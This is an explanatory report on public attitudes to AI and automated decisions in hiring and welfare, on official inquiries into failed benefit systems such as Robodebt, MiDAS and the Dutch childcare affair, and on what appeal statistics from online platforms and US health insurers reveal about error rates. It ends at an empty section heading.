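People judge AI more favorably after thinking about what is wrong with human decision-makers. In 2026, researchers led by Florian Stoeckel at the University of Exeter reported an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries, including the UK, Germany and Poland. They asked participants how likely they thought they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job with an AI recruiter and with a human recruiter. Half were asked about AI first, and the other half about human recruiters first.

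The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people worried less about discrimination by AI when they were asked to consider human recruiters first. The university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* reports that people who considered AI first worried more about human recruiters.

Because the order was random, this is good evidence that the comparison itself changed people's opinions. The researchers also registered their plan in advance. But with 11,000 participants, even a small shift would be statistically significant. The experiment also measured only worries about discrimination, which are one part of acceptance.

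The AI was the same for both groups. Stoeckel warns that public acceptance could therefore rise while an AI system remains biased, and that its supporters might talk about the failings of human recruiters instead of showing that the system works fairly. A comparison with people is legitimate if it uses evidence about both, rather than a general reminder that managers can be prejudiced. For example, an employer could publish how often its managers and its software each reject qualified applicants from different groups.

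### Benefit claimants and everyone else

Most of these experiments asked people to imagine a decision that would never affect them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared people who were claiming benefits with people who were not. Its three online studies were about AI that would decide claims faster than public servants but wrongly refuse more of them.

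| Study | Participants | Share claiming benefits | Range of AI performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 987 | 20% | 1 to 6 weeks faster than an 8-week wait, with 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals |
| UK, September 2022 | 1,462 | 48% | 0 to 3 weeks faster than a 4-week wait, with 0% to 20% more wrongful refusals |
| US, December 2024 | 800 | 50% | 0% to 50% faster than a 40-day wait, with 0% to 50% more wrongful refusals |

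In the first two studies, participants saw every combination of speed and error in the range and scored each from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, Americans would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful refusals to get a decision one week sooner. People in the UK, where the normal wait in the study was half as long, would accept a 5-point increase.

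In every combination that the researchers tested, claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide. Their scores were modestly lower on the 100-point scale, by 5.9 points in the US and 5.7 points in the UK.

The third study asked participants to choose between two AI systems, so a general preference for human decision-makers could not affect their choice. Claimants and non-claimants gave fairly similar weight to wrongful refusals, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. This is surprising, since claimants are the ones who have to wait. Faster decisions are also the main benefit governments advertise.

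The third study also defined the errors more clearly. Participants were told that public servants wrongly refused 30% of claims, and that "10% more" meant 33%. They would accept an increase of about 0.2% in wrongful refusals for each 1% cut in waiting time. To save a week, which is five of the 40 working days or 12.5%, they would therefore accept an increase of about 2.5%, from 30% to 30.75%. That is less than one percentage point, compared with 2.4 and 5 points in the earlier studies. The designs differ in other ways, but an official who relied on the earlier figures might greatly overestimate how many errors the public would tolerate.

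### How badly each group predicted the other

Dong and colleagues randomly assigned about half the participants to answer as a member of the other group would. In the US, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 6.4 points. This was slightly more than the real gap between the groups, so on average non-claimants did not foresee that claimants would be more reluctant than they were.

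In the UK study, the researchers paid participants £0.03 for each answer within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, and so anticipated only about a quarter of the real gap. Those who had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did not make detectably better predictions.

Claimants judged non-claimants' views more accurately than non-claimants judged theirs. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points in the first US study and by 0.9 points in the UK, where the error was not significantly different from zero. In the third study both groups made mistakes, but claimants correctly judged how much non-claimants valued speed, while non-claimants overestimated how much claimants valued both speed and accuracy.

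A government that consults the general public would therefore hear mainly from people who are more favourable to AI than claimants are and don't realise it. Asking them to imagine being claimants would not solve this, so the government would have to ask claimants themselves.

Telling people about a right to appeal made little difference. Some of the UK participants learned that a claimant could appeal to a public servant if the AI refused the claim. They believed it, but knowing it had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to use the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), an announcement from the organisation that runs Dong's institute, reports that the right to appeal slightly increased trust but did little to change people's basic view.

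This is consistent with the finding that a right to contest makes a procedure seem fairer. A claimant may want the right to appeal and still prefer not to need it. If she needs the money for rent, a correction that arrives two months later may be too late.

In the study, the AI was never more accurate than the public servants, so the results can't show whether claimants would accept a system that wrongly refused fewer people than they did.

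### What job seekers told the UK regulator

Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* describes four online focus groups, commissioned by the ICO, with 33 people who had recently applied for jobs. Half the participants came from demographic groups that biased software might put at a disadvantage, and the researchers chose the members of one focus group partly for their negative attitudes. Many participants had been rejected repeatedly. The discussions can therefore help explain why people object to automation, but they can't show how common each opinion is.

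The researchers described four levels of automation:

- Light-touch tools filter out applications that fail basic requirements. Most participants were comfortable with this and regarded it as an administrative step.
- Moderate tools narrow the field, and a person makes the final choice. Participants liked the balance but worried that a search for keywords would miss good candidates and reward those who stuffed their CVs with the right words.
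- Comprehensive tools assess candidates and make recommendations, with some human oversight. Most reactions were negative, although some people thought that a scored test was fairer than keywords.
- Fully automated tools make the whole decision. Everyone reacted negatively.

Participants' acceptance depended on what the software assessed, not on whether a person was involved. They accepted a light-touch filter that could reject an application without anyone reading it, because it checked facts such as whether the candidate had sent the right documents. They objected when software judged qualities such as personality or potential. This fits Qin and colleagues' argument that people resist AI where they want individual treatment.

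Some people objected to the test itself. One graduate had to pump up virtual balloons without bursting them and could not see what this had to do with the job, and having a person mark the exercise would not have made it more relevant.

Participants were also more relaxed about automation that affected someone else. Those applying for mid-level and senior jobs thought automation suited junior roles, and one said that losing a few better candidates "doesn't really matter" if ten capable ones remained. Similarly, in the UK and US benefit studies, the people least affected were the most willing to accept errors.

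Most participants did not believe that employers used full automation, but the ICO's evidence from employers suggests that some participants may already have experienced it. Almost all wanted employers to tell them, ideally before they applied, when and how such tools were used. Many admitted they probably wouldn't look for this information, so a notice buried in a privacy policy would not give them what they wanted.

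Almost all the participants also wanted a person to make the final decision. Most applicants in the Philippine trial chose an AI interviewer, but a recruiter still decided whether to hire them, so they might well have agreed.

### Whether acceptance follows accuracy

People respond to accuracy when they know about it. Zehnle's team found an average effect of −0.53 when the AI performed worse than a person, −0.23 when it performed equally well and −0.11 when it performed better. Participants in the benefit studies became less willing to use AI as its wrongful refusals increased. In the UK, loss of trust in the government was also more closely linked to wrongful refusals than to waiting times.

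But people still preferred a human decision-maker when the AI was equally good, and showed no clear preference for the AI when it was better. In the UK benefit study, the average score was 45 out of 100, slightly in favour of public servants, when the AI matched them on both speed and errors. Some of this reluctance may be reasonable. People may want someone to listen to them, or may doubt that the accuracy figures apply to an unusual case like theirs.

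Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought that an official working closely with an algorithm would be the most accurate of the four arrangements, but the laboratory comparisons suggest that this is often untrue when the algorithm is better than the person. Adding a human step can therefore make people more willing to accept a process even when it makes the decisions less accurate.

Outside experiments, people seldom know the error rate. A rejected applicant knows the result, what the employer has told her and perhaps whether a person was involved. Each of these can change her opinion even if the employer rejects just as many qualified people. On this evidence, acceptance depends only partly on how accurate people believe the decisions are, so it is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy.

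An automated system can also have high approval and still do serious harm, because its errors usually hurt only a minority. Suppose a benefits system wrongly refuses 5 of every 100 claimants. If those 5 object and the other 95 are satisfied, a survey of claimants will show 95% approval. A survey of the general public might not detect the problem, because most people have never made a claim.

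## Official inquiries into failed benefit systems

An official inquiry can demand documents and question the people who ran a system, so it can uncover serious harm to a small group of claimants that a survey may miss. Inquiries, audits and court cases have examined three large failures: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS fraud detection system, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. In each, a government wrongly accused tens of thousands of people or more. Most of the errors came from simple rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator.

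### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office holds a total for the year. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began comparing the two to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Where they did not match, it relied heavily on "income averaging", which spreads a year's earnings evenly over the fortnights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the main official inquiry, found that the department's use of this method was inaccurate and unlawful.

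Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefits from January to June, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Averaging divides A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and assigns A$1,000 to each, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule that cuts payments by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the half-year, even though she owes nothing.

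Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. But many claimants have irregular work, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains. Students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Averaging can also make a real debt too small. If the woman had claimed benefits during the months she worked and declared nothing, averaging would have found only half of her hidden income.

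Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches. Removing that step let the department raise debts in a week that would previously have taken a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or around A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

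Repayment has taken much longer than the scheme lasted. In June 2026 a Federal Court judge approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. An earlier settlement of A$112 million did not account for what the Royal Commission later uncovered. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, mostly from refunding and cancelling the debts.

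The new payments will be tax-free and should arrive before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the company that funded the class action has appealed over its share.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency had a strong financial reason to look for fraud. Unemployment peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 crisis, and by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 the agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS).

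The law professor Steve Gray told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS replaced the staff who had decided whether claimants had committed fraud. It made fraud findings without human backup until 7 August 2015, and some of them involved claims dating back to 2007, according to GovTech.

One of the Michigan system's errors was very similar to Robodebt's. Employers report wages by quarter, but claimants receive benefits by the week. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first eight weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other five. Averaging his wages over the quarter attributes $500 to every week, including the five in which he earned nothing.

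Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also had to determine whether a claimant had meant to deceive the agency. Someone who misunderstands a form and someone who lies on it can leave identical wage records. A system that uses only those records can detect an overpayment but has little basis for classifying it as fraud.

### What the 93% error figure covers

A 2016 review found that MiDAS was wrong in 93% of 22,427 cases in which the computer alone had found fraud, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases by mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), so the 93% figure covers well under half of them. Many accounts repeat the figure, and several, including The Contrarian's opinion article *The Algorithm Said No*, present it as the error rate for everything MiDAS flagged.

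The agency then reviewed the rest. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results, and the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final ones:

| Review | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
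|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The best estimate for decisions by the computer alone is therefore 85%. If the first 22,427 cases are among the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 75% of the remainder. Across all 62,784 cases in the final review, it reversed about 70%, or roughly 44,000 findings. Articles about MiDAS also cite a similar figure of 92%, but it comes from appeals, a different set of cases.

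A reversal meant that the agency no longer considered the claimant guilty of fraud. In most reversed cases, the state found that people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat, so the figures don't show that 85% of these people owed nothing. In other cases, there was no overpayment at all. Even for people who had been overpaid, the distinction matters a great deal if they face a fraud penalty. In 72% of the reversals in the interim review, the agency had averaged quarterly wages.

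The 44% error rate may be the more surprising figure, because MiDAS had referred those claims to an investigator. MiDAS did not refer cases at random, and those it referred may have been easier or harder than the others, so the figures do not show that investigators halved the error rate. The agency was also reviewing its own decisions, and the review excluded 4,955 cases that people had already settled through appeals.

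The agency promised refunds of more than $20.8 million. In 2022 the state also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit. The people affected waited nearly nine years for that settlement, according to the Ford School. The state has since hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Why most accusations can be false

Even a fairly accurate fraud test can produce mostly false accusations if fraud is rare. Suppose 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a test catches 90% of the fraud but also flags 5% of honest claims. It would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 4,900 honest ones.

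- Of the 2,000 fraudulent claims, it flags 1,800.
- Of the 98,000 honest claims, it flags 4,900.

The test flags 6,700 people as dishonest, and 4,900 of them (73%) are honest. Honest claimants outnumber dishonest ones by 49 to 1, so the test flags more honest people than dishonest ones, even though it flags only a small share of the honest group and nearly all of the dishonest group.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, s the share of fraud that the test catches and a the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, the share of accusations that are false is

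a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + sp]

Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% would lower the share of accusations that are false from 73% to 35%. If false alarms stayed at 5% but only 0.4% of claims were fraudulent, that share would be about 93%. Rare fraud alone could therefore produce a figure like Michigan's, although the state's reviews point to more basic faults in how the agency treated wages and intent.

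Human review is unusually good value here because staff would need to check only 6,700 flagged claims of the 100,000, and most of the flags would be wrong. With the figures from the earlier cost example, review would save about £439 per accusation and cost about £16, including the reviewer's own mistakes. The same reviewer did more harm than good when the system was wrong only 5% of the time.

A government can use such a test safely if it investigates each flagged case before deciding it, rather than treating the flag itself as the decision.

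### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office stopped some parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes because of very small mistakes, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Suppose a parent received €10,000 in a year but could not document €100 of her costs. She could have owed the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have required her to repay about €100.

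The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes one couple whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 as they fell behind on repayments of €1,500 a month, which was more than the mother earned. The authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though some might have entered care anyway.

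Officials took part throughout, so the decisions were not fully automated, but software influenced which families they investigated. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that the tax office used from 2013 to choose applications for manual review. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and the official who received a high-scoring case did not know why the score was high. The official could check the parent's paperwork but could not judge whether the suspicion was reasonable, so the review was close to a formality.

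In the first official response, a committee under the former minister Piet Hein Donner concluded that parents should get their benefits back but were not entitled to compensation, because the tax office had acted within the law, according to DutchNews' *Renske Leijten* (2020). A parliamentary committee disagreed in December 2020, finding that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part in an "unparalleled wrong", as DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports.

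In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, this would come to €600 million. NRC based its estimate of the number of parents on seven sources close to the process and on internal documents.

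The compensation scheme may have been reasonable despite the overpayment, because careful checks on every parent would have delayed payment to the real victims. By 2024 they were already complaining about the slow pace. A government that keeps poor records of its decisions may later have to choose between paying some people who don't qualify and making victims prove their case a second time.

### Cancelled payments in Australia, 2022–2024

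Australia started making a smaller but very similar mistake in April 2022, a few months before the Robodebt inquiry began, and did not stop until about a year after the inquiry reported. Job seekers there must complete tasks such as attending appointments. If they repeatedly fail to do so, they can lose their benefits for at least four weeks and have to apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel a job seeker's payment after a third failure in the final penalty stage, unless the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official was also supposed to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, a job seeker missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

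Nobody changed the software, so the system still cancelled a job seeker's payment as soon as an official decided, and recorded, that the person had no reasonable excuse. No official considered whether the payment should be cancelled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) therefore found the cancellations unlawful.

The error arose because the employment department's policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. The department believed the amendment merely described existing practice, so it planned no changes, and its quality checks did not find the error.

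The system made 985 unlawful cancellations between April 2022 and July 2024, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, an average of A$1,445 each.

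The department compensated only people it believed would have kept their payments if an official had considered their circumstances. Anyone else had to send in more evidence. The Ombudsman called this unfair because it required job seekers to reconstruct events from up to three years earlier to correct the government's own error.

### Other automated benefit decisions

Another Australian system, which allocates home care to older people, came under criticism in October 2026. A trained assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, and an algorithm then sets the level of funding and the priority, which determines how long the applicant waits. Since November 2025, assessors have had no power to change the result, even when they consider it clinically wrong.

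According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), one family complained that their mother, who has a progressive neurological illness, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An assessor who recognises that a case like this has unusual facts the algorithm doesn't account for can't act on them. According to Aged Care Guide, a parliamentary hearing revealed that the government had not tried out the algorithm before introducing it.

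The Ombudsman recommended letting assessors override the algorithm, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The investigation did not measure how often the algorithm was clinically wrong, so it can't show how many people overrides would help. The government expects to offer a review in exceptional circumstances from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

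American states have had similar failures. The Contrarian describes an automated system in Indiana that cut off benefits for Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed a renewal appointment while in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died. In Arkansas, an algorithm reduced disabled people's home care until a court struck it down. In Texas, legal-aid lawyers blamed the state's eligibility system for thousands of wrongful refusals, including one to a father living in a car with his young daughter. The examples were selected to support the article's case against automated refusals, but they show how badly a single error can hurt someone with no savings.

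### How the errors lasted so long

These systems had different rules but failed in much the same sequence. A government applied a faulty rule to everyone it covered, then left the people affected to prove it wrong. Under Robodebt, a claimant might need payslips from five years earlier, perhaps from a café that had since closed. The department could have asked the employer, but the scheme was meant to save the staff time this would have taken.

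Inadequate notices made decisions harder to challenge. Michigan's auditor found that the unemployment agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports. In 2014, inadequate notices left some claimants unable to appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When Australia's employment department first wrote to job seekers in 2025 about the unlawful cancellations, it did not give them the date of the cancellation.

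In January and February 2015, before Robodebt began, Australia's Department of Social Services warned that averaging would need a change in the law, according to the legal journal LSJ. The proposal that ministers considered in cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging, and so left out the most important legal risk. The Royal Commission found the proposal misleading.

Most of the pressure over Robodebt came from outside the department. By his own account in *Royal Commission blows lid on Robodebt* (2023), Andrew Wilkie, an Australian member of parliament, raised the alarm in 2016 after hearing from distressed constituents. Tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but each ruling helped only one claimant, and the department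 kept using the method for everyone else. It stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, about three years after heavy public criticism began, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

In Michigan, local reporters, lawyers and the state auditor exposed the errors, and Congressman Sander Levin pressed for a review of every case. In the Netherlands, the 2024 parliamentary inquiry concluded that the courts had offered parents no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

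The cancelled payments in Australia are a partial exception, because the department identified the error itself. It had draft legal advice about the risk by March 2024 but kept cancelling payments until July, according to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*. Better detection would have made little difference unless someone was also willing to switch the system off. The department did not announce the pause publicly until February 2025. That month, the government was still sending letters warning job seekers that they might lose their payments, although it had stopped these cancellations more than six months earlier.

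### Which failures came from automation

One way to separate the causes is to ask whether a person following the same rule by hand would have made the same mistake.

| Case | Failure of law, policy or management | What automation added |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Officials treated an annual average as proof of fortnightly income | The department raised debts far faster, without staff looking into each mismatch |
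| MiDAS | The agency averaged quarterly wages and treated overpayments as fraud | The computer alone made at least 40,195 fraud findings |
| Dutch affair | The tax office demanded full repayment for small mistakes | A risk model chose some of the families for investigation |
| Australian cancellations | The department did not put a change in the law into practice | The system cancelled payments before anyone could consider the circumstances |

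Most of the harm in the Dutch affair could have happened without automation. Officials could demand full repayment without software, and they often made that decision themselves. Without the software, some families would not have been selected, but the tax office would have treated those it investigated the same way.

The lack of human review was only part of what went wrong in Robodebt. Averaging income without other evidence was unlawful whether a person or a computer did it, so an official approving each debt under the same instructions would have made the same error. But staff investigating 400,000 people one by one could not have worked so quickly, and some would have asked for payslips. The Royal Commission concluded that automation, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

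Automation was probably most to blame in Michigan, because MiDAS made findings about claimants' intent without anyone hearing their explanations. But the 44% reversal rate in cases with an investigator suggests that the agency's approach to fraud was also faulty. Human review would have helped only if the reviewer had the time and authority to reject the accusation.

Software can also preserve an old rule after the law has changed. Staff in at least some offices might have read the new Australian law and begun asking the second question on their own. Automation's consistency, normally an advantage, meant that the computer applied the old rule in every office until someone reprogrammed it or turned it off.

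Apart from the Dutch risk model, none of these systems required artificial intelligence. Under the ICO's narrower definition, a fixed rule such as income averaging might not count as a decision by the system. A regulator that looked only at AI could miss the kind of software that caused most of the harm described here.

### What inquiries leave out

Governments set up inquiries after serious failures, so a list of scandals can't show how often automated benefit systems fail. Michigan comes closest to providing a rate, because its unemployment agency rechecked all the fraud penalties that people had not appealed. But that gives the share of accusations that were wrong, not the share of all its decisions that were wrong. It also leaves out fraud that MiDAS failed to detect.

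The same selection may partly explain why so many inquiries find that warnings were ignored. When an agency listens to its staff and corrects a faulty rule within a week, no royal commission follows. Inquiries therefore provide good evidence of how small errors grow into large ones, but much weaker evidence that most small errors do.

Audits of ordinary systems are more useful for this purpose, and some are fairly positive. In 2020 Sweden's National Audit Office examined automated decisions, including those on parental benefit and income tax. It concluded that automation had made the work more efficient, but that the agencies did too little to control and follow up the results. That is a much better verdict than Robodebt received, though weak follow-up makes it hard to know how many decisions were wrong.

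An agency could find out whether its automated decisions are correct by having staff recheck a random sample, including approvals and refusals that nobody had challenged. The staff would need to gather fresh evidence, such as payslips. If they looked only at the averaged income that had produced a false debt, they would confirm the debt.

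## What appeal records show about correcting errors

An organisation that does not recheck its own decisions depends on the people affected to report mistakes. Social media platforms in the EU and health insurers in the US publish figures on the outcomes of appeals. The main totals combine decisions made by software with those made by staff, so they are better evidence of how well correction works than of how often automation fails.

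### From a refusal to a repair

Correcting an error takes six steps, and cases drop out at each one:

1. The person gets notice of the decision. Someone whose posts a platform has quietly shown to fewer people may never find out.
2. She understands the reason. If a letter gives none, she can't tell which fact or document might change the result.
3. She appeals, which requires her to know that she can. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from a US health policy research group, cites a 2023 survey in which only 34% of people with insurance from the government-run marketplaces knew they had a right to an outside review.
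4. A reviewer sees the evidence and has the power to reverse the decision.
5. The organisation restores what she lost. A platform can put a photograph back online, but an insurer can't undo two months of pain.
6. The organisation fixes the system. Australian tribunals rejected Robodebt's income averaging case by case for years while the department carried on using it.

Appeal records begin at the third step, so they don't show how many people dropped out before it.

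### Social media decisions in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform and then before an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms in about two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

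According to the European Commission, platforms must also report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, and a common format introduced for these reports makes platforms easier to compare. The error rate depends on how a platform identifies errors. If it counted only decisions reversed on appeal, every mistake that nobody appealed would count as correct.

The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they closed. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers April 2025 to March 2026 and shows where disputes drop out of the process.

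| Stage | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Users submitted a dispute | Over 24,000 |
| The dispute was eligible | 12,400 |
| The Centre reached a decision by the end of March | 10,285 |
| The Centre saw the content before deciding | 2,907 |
| The Centre saw the content and disagreed with the platform | 1,714 |

About half the disputes were outside the Centre's scope or lacked information. In many other disputes, the platform did not send the content, and the Centre usually made a "default decision" for the user. Default decisions made up 72% of its decisions. These users won, but nobody independent had considered whether the platform was right.

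Defaults also raise the overturn rate. Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the Centre saw the content. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), more than three-quarters of the Centre's first 1,500 decisions overturned the platform's decision, a figure that probably includes defaults too.

Invalid appeals can instead make the success rate misleadingly low. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner, Automattic, lists 153 appeals by people who had reported content, of which the company approved one. But 144 of the appeals did not challenge an earlier decision, so the success rate was 1% with them included and 11% without them.

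People whose accounts had been suspended fared worst. They sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but it saw the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those cases, a lower rate than for other disputes. The lower rate is weak evidence that suspensions are more accurate than other platform decisions, because platforms may have found it easier to supply the content when their case was strong.

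Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee a correction either, because the Centre's decisions are not binding. The Centre sent platforms over 1,000 decisions on disputes from three organisations that campaign against hate speech. It sided with these groups 68% of the time, but knows of only a handful of decisions that the platforms carried out. The groups brought roughly a third of the cases in which the Centre saw the content, so its overall overturn rate depends partly on which posts these experienced campaigners chose to contest.

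These campaigners can find patterns that an individual user can't. The Centre agreed with the Slovak group digiQ in 84% of the cases it reviewed. Most involved hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. That suggests a fault in how platforms handle Slovak, which they could fix for everyone.

### Refusals by US health insurers

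Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. This requirement is almost universal in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. The first two rows below come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), and the third comes from KFF's marketplace study.

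| Type of decision | Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% |

The Medicare Advantage figures include partial refusals and partial successes, such as approval for 10 of 14 therapy sessions. The marketplace figures cover only claims from providers in the insurer's network. Many of the refused claims were probably not worth appealing, because 25% of insurers' reasons for refusal were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, and only 5% concerned whether the treatment was medically necessary.

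The large differences in success rates don't necessarily reflect differences in accuracy. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to review their refusals closely at the first appeal, which may help explain why more of those appeals succeed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). An appeal may also succeed because the doctor had originally left out a document, in which case the insurer's first decision was reasonable on the evidence it had.

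In the 2025 figures, 67% of Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded, compared with 47% in privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in marketplace plans. The 67% figure covers only the largest insurers and excludes urgent requests, so the drop from the earlier 80.7% is not good evidence that the success rate fell.

People often don't appeal even when they have a good chance of winning. Customers of Ambetter, the most popular marketplace plan, appealed only 7% of its prior authorisation refusals in 2025 and won more than half of those appeals, according to ProPublica's *Delayed Cancer Treatment. Missed Medication*. Some of those who did not appeal said they didn't know their rights or how the process worked.

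Richie Jones, an Ambetter customer, still had cancer after surgeons removed his prostate. His oncologist asked for proton therapy, and Ambetter refused on the advice of an oncologist working with the insurer. When Jones's doctor appealed, Ambetter refused again on the advice of a different reviewer, an obstetrician-gynaecologist, whose expertise was less relevant. Doctors advised on both refusals, so these were not automated decisions.

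Patient advocates have argued that AI alone made some Medicare Advantage decisions, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Overturn rates can't show whether they are right, because the measures that insurers must publish don't distinguish a refusal by software from one that a clinician signed.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

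Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 80 win. The overturn rate is 80%. Even if the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

Of the 1,000 refusals, 80 are known to have been wrong and 20 right. Nobody has checked the other 900, so the total number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 80 to 980.

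In general, if R people are refused, A appeal and W win, the error rate lies between

W/R and 1 − (A − W)/R

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − A/R, the share of people who did not appeal. A higher or lower overturn rate shifts the range but doesn't narrow it.

The range is about 9% to 98% for Medicare Advantage in 2024 and 0.1% to 99.8% for marketplace claims. The marketplace range is so wide that it provides almost no information.

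The true error rate is unlikely to be at either end, but it is hard to know whether the overturn rate on appeal is too high or too low an estimate. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would raise the overturn rate above the error rate. But others with strong cases are too ill to appeal or never receive a proper explanation, which would lower it. When Michigan's unemployment agency rechecked the fraud findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them, compared with 92% on appeal.

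The range is also unreliable if reviewers make mistakes. An insurer that rejects every appeal would have an overturn rate of zero no matter how bad its decisions were.

### How random audits narrow the range

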